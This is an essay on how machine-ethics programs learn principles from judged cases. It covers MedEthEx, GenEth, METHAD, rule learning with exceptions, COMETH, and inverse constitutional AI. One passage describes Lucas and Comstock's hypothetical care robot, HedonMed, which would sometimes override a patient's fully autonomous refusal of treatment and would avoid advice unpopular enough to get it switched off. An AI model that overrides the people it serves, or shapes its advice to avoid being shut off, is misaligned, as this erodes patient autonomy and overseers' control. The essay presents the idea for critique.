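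Hardly any ethicist would leave a panicking patient to suffer severe harm without a second conversation, so the last row can be dropped. The choice between Ross and equal weighting then depends on a single case that no ethicist judged in training, a refusal that isn't fully autonomous, with some harm at stake and nothing else. Such cases may be rare under these scales. The chemotherapy patient's earlier death counted as both a harm and a lost benefit, and anyone who scores that way will rarely find a harm without a lost benefit.

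Anderson and colleagues write that they reached their principle by abstracting it from cases and "then testing that principle on further cases". But they don't report which cases these were, who judged them or what the verdicts were. In their plot of the dilemma, they mark all 14 untrained cases as positive, including the two that dominance leaves open, without giving a source for this. They also describe how checking could continue, by looking for a positive case that the rule doesn't cover or a negative case that it does, and refining the rule if one turns up.

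Fifteen years later, in Anderson and colleagues' 2021 interview, Susan Anderson repeats the statement about further cases and the claim about Ross, again without giving the cases. The questions that five ethicists answered for GenEth included the dilemma about refused treatment, but Anderson and Anderson spell out only the questions about driving, so a reader can't tell whether the ethicists were asked about the deciding case. Asking a dozen bioethicists to judge that case would test the claim about Ross better than anything in these papers.

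### Lucas and Comstock's objection

The antibiotic verdict settles half of the dilemma's cases, nine including its own. It is also the verdict a utilitarian is most likely to reject. Asking the man again would mean an irritating conversation but might save his life, so someone who cares only about happiness would probably ask, unless his mind plainly can't be changed.

This is a concrete version of an objection that Lucas and Comstock (2015) raise in *Do machines have prima facie duties?* The Andersons had argued that Ross's theory is better than its rivals partly because it allows for "needed exceptions". Lucas and Comstock reply that this begs the question, because the Andersons treat the exceptions people ordinarily make as data when it is still an open problem in moral theory whether those exceptions are justified.

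The suspicion of circularity has some basis, because Anderson and colleagues rejected Bentham's theory for disagreeing with ethicists' intuitions about individual rights. They then trained the replacement on ethicists' intuitions, so the learned rule was unlikely to agree with Bentham on such cases.

Lucas and Comstock instead defend satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that happiness is the only good and that an action is right if it can be expected to produce enough happiness, even if not the most possible. They combine it with the philosopher R. M. Hare's idea that people should follow familiar moral rules when they lack time or information. These rules are justified only by their results and give way to a full calculation when one is possible.

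In a draft of the chapter, they imagine a care robot, HedonMed, that works this way. At first its advice would resemble that of EthEl, the Andersons' system for medication reminders. As it learned more about what makes patients happy, it could depart from the familiar rules, and in rare cases it would override a fully autonomous refusal, which EthEl never does. In the reminder case, they say their theory gives the same verdict as the Andersons'.

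The draft gets some facts about EthEl wrong. It describes the program as adding up each action's three scores and choosing the higher total. In the antibiotic case, trying again totals 3 and accepting totals −2, so this method would return "try again", the opposite of the training verdict. The draft also describes prima facie duties as absolute ones, when the point of the term is that stronger duties can override them. (For fully autonomous refusals the description happens to fit, because the first clause lets nothing override them.)

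With this correction, the objection doesn't apply to the format of the rule. Because the scales are finite, a set of clauses can express any rule under which doing better on a duty never counts against an action, with one clause for each weakest combination of differentials that is enough to favor the action. "Add up the scores and take the higher total" is such a rule. Changing the antibiotic verdict to "try again" would also produce a very different result. One clause that fits the changed training set requires only a nonmaleficence differential of at least 1, and would have the doctor press any patient who risks any harm, no matter how autonomous the refusal is.

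Michael Anderson makes a similar point in the 2021 interview, saying that utilitarians might regard net good as the only ethically relevant feature. A utilitarian could enter that one feature into GenEth and get a one-clause principle. Anderson prefers a longer list because it helps to show the reasoning behind a decision. This is a good reason for a more detailed explanation, but it doesn't help determine which verdicts are correct.

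The format excludes the satisficing part of the theory. Suppose an action is good enough if it scores at least 0 for happiness. A satisficer is then indifferent between +2 and +1, since both are good enough, but prefers 0 to −1. The differential is 1 in both cases, so the program can't treat them differently.

Lucas and Comstock are right about the verdicts, and the Andersons have two possible replies. One is that they train only on cases where ethicists agree. This is awkward because Lucas and Comstock are ethicists, and their theory makes the antibiotic verdict contestable. If enough of their colleagues shared the doubt, the Andersons would have to remove the case from the training set, and dominance would no longer support eight other cases.

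The other reply is that HedonMed has the same problem. The draft assumes that consequences determine what is right, and it leaves out several rival theories because their assumptions differ from its own. It acknowledges that both programs start from expert intuitions and says they could hardly start anywhere else. HedonMed could later depart from those intuitions, but its users would have only the utilitarian theory for judging whether that was an improvement. The draft also has HedonMed avoid advice so far from prevailing opinion that people would switch it off, which ties it to intuition again.

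Both programs therefore contain a contested moral view. The one in MedEthEx is easier to find and change because it consists mainly of one verdict about one patient.

### Features that change sides

Utilitarians and the Andersons agree that more of a good thing is always better, other things being equal. Moral particularists reject even this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes two ways to understand a principle such as "don't break promises". As an absolute principle, it means that breaking a promise is always wrong overall. As a contributory principle, it means only that breaking a promise always counts against an act, which may still be right because of its other features. Ross's duties are contributory. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes him as both an inspiration and a foil for modern particularists.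 He gave up absolute principles, but he held that a duty such as gratitude always carries some weight.

Dancy and other particularists think that a feature can count in favour of one act and against another. Pleasure, a common example, usually makes an act better, but a torturer's pleasure in his work makes it worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* traces the view mainly to the observation that principles often have exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions too.

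The Andersons' format can't represent a feature that counts for an action in one case and against it in another. Suppose two friends are wrestling roughly, and a security robot can stop them or let them carry on. The ethicists judge that the robot should let them carry on, which has the differentials (−2, 2, 0) on preventing harm, respecting autonomy and enjoyment. In a second case, everything is the same except that a crowd has gathered and enjoys seeing them get hurt. The ethicists think the crowd's enjoyment makes it worse to let the fight continue, and now want the robot to stop it. If enjoyment counts as a good, letting the friends carry on has the differentials (−2, 2, 2).

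Any clause that covers the first case has minimums no higher than −2, 2 and 0, so it also covers the second case. But the second verdict makes that pair of actions a negative example, so no complete and consistent rule exists, however many clauses the program adds.

The clauses are still more flexible than Ross's critics might expect, because a duty can lose all its influence. Once a refusal is fully autonomous, the amount of harm makes no difference to MedEthEx's verdict. The format lets a feature matter a great deal in one case and not at all in another. It rules out only a change of direction, where a feature counts for an action in one case and against it in another.

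This restriction can affect real advice. On MedEthEx's autonomy scale, accepting a refusal always scores at least +1 and trying again always scores −1. Suppose a domineering relative has talked a patient out of a drug that would make him somewhat more comfortable. A particularist could say that accepting this refusal does nothing for the patient's autonomy, because it lets the relative's interference succeed, and that the doctor respects the patient more by asking again in private. MedEthEx still scores accepting as better for autonomy and returns "accept".

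### How far GenEth's answer goes

Anderson and Anderson claim that GenEth has "no a priori knowledge" of a domain's features, degrees and duties. The ethicist supplies them case by case.

This answers Misselhorn's complaint about coarse principles, since an ethicist who cares about privacy can add it. It also answers part of Lucas and Comstock's objection, because the program doesn't favour Ross's list over Bentham's single item. The moral content now comes from the ethicist, and a reader can inspect it case by case.

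The reply doesn't address the assumptions built into the format. GenEth still compares actions only by their differentials, and once there is a duty to maximise or minimise a feature, that direction applies to every later case in the domain.

An ethicist faced with the case of the wrestling friends could still get a rule out of GenEth by replacing "enjoyment" with two features, innocent enjoyment to maximise and enjoyment of other people's pain to minimise. Defenders of general principles often answer particularists in this way. They may be right that a feature is badly drawn whenever it seems to count for an action in one case and against it in another. But GenEth is built on that assumption. The ethicist can always divide a feature again to fit her verdicts, so no series of cases could show that particularism is true.

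Frequent division would still weaken the support that verdicts give to new cases. In MedEthEx, four verdicts could settle 12 further cases because all 18 shared the same three duties. Each new feature multiplies the number of possible cases, and a verdict supports a smaller share of them. This is because dominance works only where the new action does at least as well on every feature. If the ethicist needed a new feature for almost every case, the program could still produce a rule, but nearly all its answers about new cases would come from the preference for general clauses.

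The Andersons expect the list of features to stay short. In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson says machines will work in particular domains with a limited number of relevant features, and Michael Anderson thinks the total number is probably not infinite. A short list seems reasonable for reminding people about pills. One could check this by recording how often an ethicist needs a new feature over fifty or a hundred cases, whereas the published examples stop at four and six cases.

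Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because without one, four verdicts would settle only those four cases. But MedEthEx's printed clauses and GenEth's graph of cases and clauses do not show which answers follow from a verdict by dominance and which come from the program's preference. For the panicking patient, a doctor would see a clause and the chemotherapy case supporting it, but no sign that the ethicists' verdicts had left the question open.

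## Other ways to learn from judged cases

When a doctor asks MedEthEx about a patient's refusal, the program returns "accept" or "try again" without showing how close the case was. An ethics committee might prefer a less definite answer, such as "probably treat". A complete and consistent rule also can't reflect conflicting verdicts, as when ten people out of 17 support an action and three blame the person who did it. MedEthEx also needs a score for every duty, while people handle missing facts with rules that have exceptions, such as "don't discuss a client's account with a caller unless you know she is entitled to hear about it".

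Four later projects learn from judged cases but produce something other than the Andersons' clauses. METHAD returns a graded answer, Abeer Dyoub's group learns rules with exceptions, Lisa Dargasz's delivery robot learns reasons and their order of priority, and COMETH groups scenarios by how people's judgments split.

### METHAD's weighted network

Meier and colleagues rejected symbolic rules for METHAD, their clinical adviser, partly because such rules deal only in true and false. This objection only partly applies to the Andersons' clauses, which return an ungraded answer but take graded scores. Meier and colleagues also argued, more convincingly, that so many factors interact in clinical cases that a full set of rules would be long and convoluted. MedEthEx needed four clauses for 18 possible cases. METHAD has twenty inputs, and even if each had only two possible values, there would be over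 a million possible cases.

METHAD instead uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of named concepts joined by weighted connections. The map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes stand for facts about the case, such as the patient's capacity to decide, and others for the principles of beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy. The team's ethicists advised on which concepts to include and which to connect. For example, capacity has a positive connection to autonomy because greater capacity means greater autonomy.

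To judge a case, the network calculates each node's value by adding up the values of the nodes that feed into it, weighted by their connections, and using an S-shaped curve to turn the total into a number between 0 and 1. It repeats this until the values settle. The output node's final value is the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

Suppose, with made-up weights, that beneficence has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 2, and the patient's refusal has a value of 0.9 and a weight of −3. The total is 1.8 − 2.7 = −0.9, which a standard S-shaped curve turns into 0.29, so the advice is not to treat. If the refusal is weighted only −1.5, the total is 0.45 and the output is 0.61, so the advice is to treat the patient against his will.

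A genetic algorithm finds the weights. It starts with random sets of weights and keeps those whose outputs come closest to the ethicists' answers. It then combines them into new sets, makes occasional random changes, and repeats the process until the results are good enough or stop improving.

The answers came from 69 cases in published collections. Meier and colleagues didn't use court rulings, because law and ethics can diverge, or opinion surveys, because clinical cases are too detailed for them. They also avoided their own hospital's ethics committee, to limit regional bias. Where a collection didn't suggest a solution, the institute's ethics team supplied the decision that a committee would most likely make. METHAD therefore learns to imitate ethics committees, and Meier and colleagues note that such committees' decisions aren't morally objective. The researchers also added variants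 of the cases with a single input changed, so that the algorithm could learn which inputs matter.

METHAD was trained on two thirds of the cases and tested on the rest, using three different splits and ten networks per split. Counting any output of at least 0.5 as approval, METHAD agreed with the ethicists on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases (about 17 of 23). Agreement on test cases was 92% for refusals of treatment, 60% for futile treatment and 27% for mental health, though the mental health category had only three cases.

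Whether 75% is a good score depends on how evenly the ethicists' answers were split. If they favoured treatment in two thirds of the cases, a program that always returned "treat" would score 67%.

At first, when competent patients refused a highly beneficial treatment, METHAD's recommendation to treat them was 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answer. In most training cases, a treatment with large benefits and few risks was the right choice, so few cases taught the network that a refusal can override these factors. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding variants in which autonomy decides the case.

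MedEthEx learned the same point from the antibiotic patient case alone. A weighted network needs more examples to give autonomy enough weight, but it can give a graded answer.

A reader can compare each of the 54 weights with what ethicists would expect, but the weights' combined effect is much harder to see. METHAD also plots how its values change during the calculation. For a competent patient who refuses life-saving treatment, the recommendation spikes early because of the medical benefit, then falls as the refusal takes effect. This pattern probably just reflects the order in which values pass through the network, though it looks like someone changing their mind. Meier and colleagues concede that the process is more opaque than a good discussion among clinical ethicists.

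### Objections to METHAD, and a comparison with ChatGPT

Coin and Dubljević object that METHAD's output has no neutral midpoint, which they think biases its interpretation towards intervention. The 0.5 cutoff does force a choice, but it treats the two sides equally except when the output is exactly 0.5. The objection is a better argument for adding an "undecided" range, though Meier and colleagues do show users the numerical output so that they can spot borderline cases. METHAD's early errors with refusals are stronger evidence of a bias towards intervention, and they came from the mix of training cases.

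Coin and Dubljević prefer a model that scores the agent, the deed and the consequences separately, from −2 to 2, with 0 for missing information. The overall judgment is positive if all three scores are positive and negative if all three are negative. At first, they would let machines decide only in these clear cases. This approach resembles the Andersons' dominance assumption without learned trade-offs. It would be safer, but it would give no advice about the antibiotic patient, whose case is hard because the considerations conflict.

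*Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) compares METHAD with ChatGPT. Its evidence about ChatGPT is a case that Rahimzadeh and colleagues published in 2023, in which a woman who is 36 weeks pregnant refuses a caesarean section that would reduce the risk to her and the baby. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles but did not recommend a course of action. Meier found that it confused what the patient wanted with what was medically advisable, and that it treated overriding her wishes for her own sake as equivalent to overriding them for the baby's sake. So it had trouble with the same kind of case as METHAD, a competent refusal that affects only the patient.

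Meier's main point is that ChatGPT and METHAD can be understood in different ways. ChatGPT gives reasons in words, though these may not be what produced its answer, while METHAD gives no verbal reasons but has weights that people can inspect. He would like a tool that gives both a precise judgment and a verbal justification.

Meier considers a numerical comparison difficult because the two systems have different inputs and outputs. But someone could describe the 69 cases in words and ask a chatbot for a number between 0 and 1. Chatbots may decline to give a definite answer, as Meier says, but in the ValuePrism study 12 language models did choose between two recommendations. A single case from 2023 is also weak evidence about current models, and Meier warns against generalising from one model to its successors.

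### Rules with exceptions

In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi keep the rules readable but change what they can express. They start from codes of conduct for customer service. One company's code promises to "ensure all correspondence is easy to understand, professional and accurate". This is hard to apply to a particular reply, and experts can't write detailed rules for every situation in advance, so the group learns the detailed rules from replies that a person has judged.

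Dyoub and colleagues combine ILP with answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a rule can include a "not" condition. The condition holds when the program has no grounds for believing a given fact, so a conclusion that depends on it is withdrawn if that fact is added later. They think this suits ethical rules because ethical rules allow exceptions.

The trainer enters plain facts about each case and labels the action unethical or not unethical. The trainer does not score duties, because the group doubts that anyone can grade their importance from −2 to 2.

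Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, apply the method to a robot called Hal, in an example adapted from Trevor Bench-Capon. Carla, who lives in a care home, asks Hal to take some insulin for her from Dave, another resident. Hal consults his human teacher, Robin, who asks whether Hal knows if Dave is diabetic. The training set has six cases about taking insulin from someone:

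| Resident | Time | Does Hal know that the resident isn't diabetic? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | no | unethical |
| p1 | 5 | yes | not unethical |
| p2 | 2 | yes | not unethical |
| p2 | 7 | no | unethical |
| p4 | 3 | yes | not unethical |
| p5 | 4 | no | unethical |

XHAIL, the ILP program, learns a rule in three steps:

1. It lists the conclusions that need an explanation, here the three "unethical" labels.
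2. For each one, it collects every permitted condition that holds in that case. It then replaces the particular resident and time with variables, so that the condition can apply to anyone.
3. It removes as many conditions and duplicate rules as it can while still getting every label right.

The learned rule is that taking insulin from a person is unethical unless Hal knows that the person isn't diabetic. If the rule were "unethical if the person is diabetic", Hal could take insulin from anyone whose medical record was missing. Under the learned rule, taking Dave's insulin is unethical until Hal finds out that Dave isn't diabetic.

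But the program had very little to discover. Apart from the person and the time, the only conditions it could use were "Hal knows that the resident isn't diabetic" and its opposite. They didn't include Dave's consent, so under this rule Hal may take a non-diabetic resident's insulin without asking.

The facts also hold only for a single moment. In a second example, the learned rule forbids helping a resident go out while they are positive for COVID-19. Dyoub and colleagues describe Hal refusing to take Sara to the gym because she tested positive two days earlier. The rule supports this refusal only if something else carries her test result forward. In the training data, a case where a resident goes out one time step after being positive is labeled "not unethical".

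The customer-service rules have a similar weakness. In one example, an employee promotes a product as environmentally friendly although this is irrelevant to the customer's question. The learned rule is that an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan and is irrelevant. In the training set, all three unethical answers have both properties and the two acceptable answers have neither. Either condition alone would therefore fit just as well and give a shorter rule, which XHAIL is supposed to prefer. The published rule is the most sensible of the three, because it lets an employee mention the environment to a customer who cares about it and doesn't forbid small talk, but the five examples don't show that it is the right one.

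XHAIL also has to start again from all the cases whenever a new one arrives, so it slows down as they accumulate. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) therefore trains a chatbot with ILED, which revises its current rule instead. In the first case, the chatbot advertises, without evidence, something as a healthy way to lose weight. ILED learns from this that every answer is unethical, an overreaction like that of GenEth's car, which never took control after learning from one case. The second case, a well-supported answer, narrows the rule to claims without supporting evidence. By the fourth case, ILED has also learned a rule against spreading false beliefs.

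The answer in that fourth case exploits the customer's emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer marks it acceptable. The two rules therefore seem to let the chatbot frighten customers with true statements, even though Dyoub and colleagues describe manipulating customers through fear as unethical.

These papers demonstrate the method on a few constructed examples and don't measure how well the rules work on new cases. The rules are easy to read, but someone still has to decide whether a slogan is "sensitive" or an answer "relevant", and these words are nearly as vague as the original code. The rules also label actions one at a time. If Carla might die without insulin and Dave might be diabetic, a second rule could make refusing her unethical too, and the rules would give Hal no way to choose.

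### Reasons and priorities on the bridge

Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), deals with such conflicts by ranking the rules. In the thesis, a robot uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. It has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge sometimes fall into the water, and the robot can also push them in by colliding with them. Anyone in the water soon drowns unless the robot rescues them.

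One could simply add rewards for moral behaviour, but Dargasz argues that this tends to build in consequentialism, because it judges actions by their outcomes. The thesis instead gives the robot a separate set of reasons, based on the philosopher John Horty's account of default rules. A default rule links a fact to an obligation that holds unless something defeats it. The robot learns these rules from a moral judge, for example a group of the people affected, who tells it which reason it overlooked:

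1. At first the robot has no moral rules, so it goes on with its delivery while someone drowns. The judge tells it that a person in the water was a reason for a rescue, and it adds the rule "if someone is in the water, rescue them".
2. In the same way, it can learn the rule "if someone is on the bridge, don't push them off".
3. Now suppose that one person is drowning and another is blocking the bridge, so that the robot can't reach the water in time without pushing. Both rules apply, and the robot can't obey both. The judge's feedback on what it does in such cases teaches it which rule has priority.

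Other parts of the system then turn the obligations into behaviour, for instance by blocking actions that would push someone.

The judge's stated reason is valuable because many rules can fit the same verdict. If it happened to be raining when the robot ignored the drowning person, "you should have stopped" would also fit the rule "stop when it rains". GenEth made this kind of mistake in the bale of hay case, when it attributed the verdict to the collision rather than the danger to people. A judge who named the reason could have ruled that out. But a robot that learns from the judge's reasons depends on those reasons being right, and Schwitzgebel suspected that some philosophers choose a principle to fit a verdict they have already reached.

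Dargasz writes that a robot that ranks rescue first, and therefore pushes someone off the bridge to save a drowning person, is arguably reasoning soundly. Many people would disagree. The robot's ranking conflicts with Ross's, which puts avoiding harm above benefiting people, and the situation resembles the trolley case Push. The person who falls off the bridge will drown too unless the robot also rescues them. As described, the ranking ignores numbers, so the robot would do the same with five people on the bridge. Dargasz discusses the neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem for the framework.

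Dargasz built a prototype and reports promising first results in simulated bridge worlds, where the robot learned its reasons from feedback and acted on them. But the judge in these experiments was a rule-based program, so the robot was learning from rules that someone had already written down. The results show that the learning mechanism can work, but not that human judges would give reasons consistent enough to learn from.

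### COMETH's contexts

COMETH doesn't need consistent verdicts. Morlat and colleagues use a language model to reduce each of their 300 scenarios to its main action, such as "performs euthanasia", and then group the scenarios by action. Within each group, COMETH compares how participants' answers were split between "blame", "neutral" and "support". It adds a new scenario to an existing cluster if their splits are close enough, and otherwise starts a new cluster. It also merges clusters that become very similar. Each cluster is a "moral context", a set of scenarios in which people's judgments of the action are split in roughly the same way. A theft that 40% of people blame can end up in a different context from one that 80% blame.

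A language model then writes short phrases describing what the scenarios in each cluster have in common and marks which phrases apply to each scenario. COMETH learns weights for the phrases and uses them to assign a scenario to a context. It predicts the most common answer in that context.

For example, COMETH put the scenario of the farmer who shoots a stranger in a context with 59% support, 33% neutral and 8% blame. Its phrases for the scenario included "rural barn" and "late at night".

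Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority's answer about 60% of the time, against about 30% for language models that judged the scenarios directly. Their detailed results are less impressive. Qwen 80B, the only one of the three models that always answered in the required format, matched the majority 44–46% of the time on its own and 57–63% with COMETH. The ranges cover different wordings of the prompt:

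| Action | Qwen alone | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 90–92% |
| Stealing | 30–36% | 76–82% |
| Euthanasia | 10–24% | 62–76% |
| Illegal protest | 58–68% | 52–56% |
| Lying to support someone | 56–60% | 30–40% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 42–46% | 26–36% |

COMETH was much better on three actions and worse on the other three. Even the 57–63% may be too high, because the language model seems to have written its phrases after seeing all the scenarios, including those held back for testing.

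The phrases and weights are easy to read, but they can be wrong about the scenario. For "A father steals food to feed his starving children", the phrases marked as true include "food for family" and "urgent need", but also "during disaster", "from warehouses", "snacks from cafeteria" and "winter essentials", which the scenario doesn't mention, so an explanation that cited them would be false. The prompts told the model to avoid moral terms, so the phrases describe the setting, and a reader has to work out why "urgent need" might excuse a theft.

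### Comparing the four methods

| Method | Input | Learning step | Output | Result | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METHAD | 69 clinical cases with ethicists' answers | a genetic algorithm adjusts the weights of a network | a number from 0 to 1 | 92% agreement on training cases, 75% on test cases | named nodes and weights, but their combined effect is hard to see |
| Rules with exceptions (Dyoub and colleagues) | facts about each case and the label "unethical" or "not unethical" | ILP searches for short rules that fit the labels | if–then rules that can include "unless" | worked examples only | very readable, but terms such as "relevant" stay vague |
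| The delivery robot (Dargasz) | feedback from a judge who names the reason | the robot adds default rules and ranks them | obligations, with priorities when they conflict | promising first tests with a simulated judge | the robot's reasons and their ranking are explicit |
| COMETH | 300 scenarios with the split of laypeople's answers | clustering by split, then weights for descriptive phrases | a context and its most common answer | 57–63% agreement with the majority, using Qwen 80B | phrases and weights are readable, but some phrases don't fit the scenario |

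## Having a language model write the principles

In COMETH, a language model writes phrases describing each scenario, and learned weights map those phrases to a judgment. Language models can also write whole principles, usually from the pairwise preference data that companies and researchers collect to train and rank chatbots. Each record contains a user's prompt, two replies and somebody's choice of the better reply, usually without the reason for the choice. It has the same form as a positive case in the Andersons' systems, a pair with the preferred option first.

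A constitution is a list of natural-language principles meant to explain or guide such choices. The term comes from Constitutional AI, a training method that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. People write the principles, and a language model uses them to judge replies. Later researchers did the reverse and derived the principles from the judgments.

### From one pair to a constitution

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a public dataset. A user writes the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" The first reply apologizes for not speaking the user's language and asks them to rephrase the problem in English. The second, which is longer, offers help, names the two unknown words and asks for more context. The annotator preferred the second.

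Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, present a method, ICAI for short, that turns a set of such pairs into a constitution in five steps:

1. A language model receives each pair with the preferred reply marked, and proposes principles that could explain the choice. For the nonsense message it might propose "select the response that names the unclear words" and "select the response with the friendlier tone".
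2. An embedding model converts each principle into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. A clustering algorithm then groups principles that nearly repeat one another.
3. The program keeps one randomly chosen principle from each cluster.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. It votes for one of the replies or marks the principle as not relevant, and the program compares the votes with the original choices.
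5. The program removes principles that don't help to predict the choices, along with any that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

Suppose there are 100 pairs, and the principle about tone is relevant to 40 of them. If it gets 26 right and 14 wrong, its score is 12. MedEthEx would reject a clause with even one such error, because a clause must not cover any negative case. If another principle is relevant to only eight pairs, the 10% threshold removes it even if it gets all eight right. This could easily happen to a principle against helping people to commit crimes, since few users ask for such help.

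To check the finished constitution, a language model reads it and then chooses between the replies in each pair without seeing the original choice. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the model's choice matches the original. Random guessing gets 50%. ICAI aims to find the constitution with the highest agreement, given a maximum number of principles.

Findeis and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with known principles, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. With 30 pairs per dataset, the constitutions often came close to the original principles.

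They then used AlpacaEval, in which four people had judged each of 648 pairs, and took the majority's choice as correct. They extracted constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution, because its training had already given it similar preferences. High agreement on such data is therefore weak evidence that the constitution explains the choices.

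For a harder test, they reversed every choice, so that the worse reply counted as preferred. The model agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% of the time with one extracted from those choices. With 324 pairs each for training and testing, the figures were 34% and 61%. In this test, the principles clearly gave the model information it would not have supplied itself.

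A principle can predict people's choices without being their reason for making them. In two large datasets, a principle favouring "overly lengthy" replies matched about 57% of the relevant choices, though presumably nobody preferred a reply because it was too long. Findeis and colleagues warn that their principles only correlate with the choices, and that several constitutions may fit them equally well.

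The nonsense message shows how this can happen. In HelpSteer2, the annotator explained that the first reply was a little snarky and that asking for English seemed dismissive. The second reply is also more detailed, which is the more obvious explanation for the preference. ICAI doesn't use annotators' explanations, so it could easily learn to favour detail.

### Better candidates, and an alternative

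A weak principle from the first step can reach the final constitution, because the later steps select principles but never rewrite them. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that many candidate principles were too specific. One was to select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce.

They made two versions of a fix. In the first, they asked the language model for more general principles and kept the principle nearest the centre of each cluster instead of a random one. In the second, they also grouped the pairs by how the two replies in each pair differed in content, style and sentiment. The model then wrote principles for three similar pairs at a time.

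| Data | Original ICAI | First version | Second version | Irrelevant principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rewritten to follow known principles | 92.00% | 94.00% | 93.00% | 62.50% |
| Pairs with clearly different ratings | 71.20% | 73.80% | 76.20% | 46.95% |
| Ordinary pairs about harmlessness | 60.65% | 60.55% | 60.75% | 56.60% |

The first row has only 50 test pairs, so the gain from 92% to 94% is one pair. The second row has 500, so its five-point gain is more convincing. The changes made no difference on the ordinary data. The last column is more worrying, because a constitution about things like cats and dogs scored only about four points lower there than the extracted ones.

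Henneking and Beger also asked a language model to rate how similar the extracted principles were to the known ones, from 1 to 10. The extracted principles' ratings of 5.0 to 5.4 are hard to interpret, because the known principles averaged only 5.8 when compared with themselves.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start by looking for ways in which the two replies in a pair tend to differ, rather than asking a language model to guess why somebody chose one. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers, and the program subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then rewrites the difference as a combination of features from a set of 32, using about four per pair on average.

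The features have no names at first. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 more pairs, and the program drops the feature if its labels don't match the feature's values well enough. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a reply's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

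Measured as improvement over chance, these weights predicted choices about two thirds as well as an opaque model trained for the purpose. Movva and colleagues also had written explanations from some annotators, which the program never saw. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for the same number of randomly chosen inactive features. This is good evidence that many of the features are related to people's reasons, though a third of the explanations would have matched by chance.

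Anyone can see how this method combines the considerations, because the program adds up weights. The Andersons rejected this kind of rule as too crude. The descriptions also only approximate what the network measures, and Movva and colleagues recommend looking at the underlying pairs before trusting a description.

### Discoverer, annotator, executor

In ICAI, a language model reads the list of principles and picks a reply, with no record of how it weighed one principle against another. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, including Findeis, 2026) separates the process into three roles. The discoverer proposes principles. The annotator decides which reply in each pair each principle favours, if it applies. The executor turns the principles into one choice.

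The executor is usually a language model, but it could be something much simpler. A majority vote picks the reply that more principles favour. A priority vote uses only the most accurate principle that applies. A program can also learn a decision tree from the votes, or a large collection of small trees called boosted trees.

Clifford and colleagues compared these executors on three datasets (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena) with six language models, from GPT-4o-mini to DeepSeek v3.1. For each of the 18 combinations, they extracted candidate principles and gave the same 30 to every executor. They chose the 30 one at a time, always adding the principle that most improved the majority vote on the training pairs.

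They also tested a refinement of ICAI, named ICAI+. It tries each candidate on up to 100 training pairs and discards it early if it rarely applies or is often wrong. If a candidate is only fairly accurate, the discoverer sees some pairs where it succeeds and some where it fails, and rewrites it. The results on new pairs, averaged over the 18 combinations, were:

| Executor | Agreement with people's choices: ICAI | ICAI+ | Agreement with the language model executor: ICAI | ICAI+ |
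|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Boosted trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote chose the same reply in 73.4% of pairs. Random guessing would give 50% agreement, so this is roughly midway between chance and full agreement. In the other pairs, the winning reply depended on who or what applied the principles.

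Refinement raised the figure to 78.4%. The 95% confidence intervals are about four points either way, so they overlap, but every executor moved closer to the language model. With the refined principles, the simple majority vote came within one percentage point of the language model's accuracy. This is the most encouraging result in the study for anyone who wants a decision procedure they can inspect.

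The original principles were often too narrow to help a voting rule much. In one combination, half of the 30 principles applied to no more than about two of the 520 training pairs, and at least half applied to none of the 128 test pairs. One typical principle favours more specific hashtags. GenEth would produce similarly narrow principles if an ethicist gave it a new feature for every awkward case.

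Clifford and colleagues suggest that the language model did better with such lists because it filled the gaps with its own preferences. If so, part of its accuracy doesn't come from the constitution. This fits the AlpacaEval result, where GPT-4o did equally well without one.

The refined principles cover more pairs, since ICAI+ discards candidates that rarely apply. Several contain exceptions, which narrow a principle to make it more accurate. One favours "concrete feature specifics, except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". Others are harder to understand, such as one that recommends accurate instructions unless correctness is the main focus, in which case it recommends accuracy.

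### Does a principle mean the same to another model?

An executor that works from votes depends on the annotator, which is also a language model. Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six models and had every model apply all 60 to the test pairs. They checked whether the models agreed on a principle's relevance and, when two models both considered it relevant, whether they chose the same reply.

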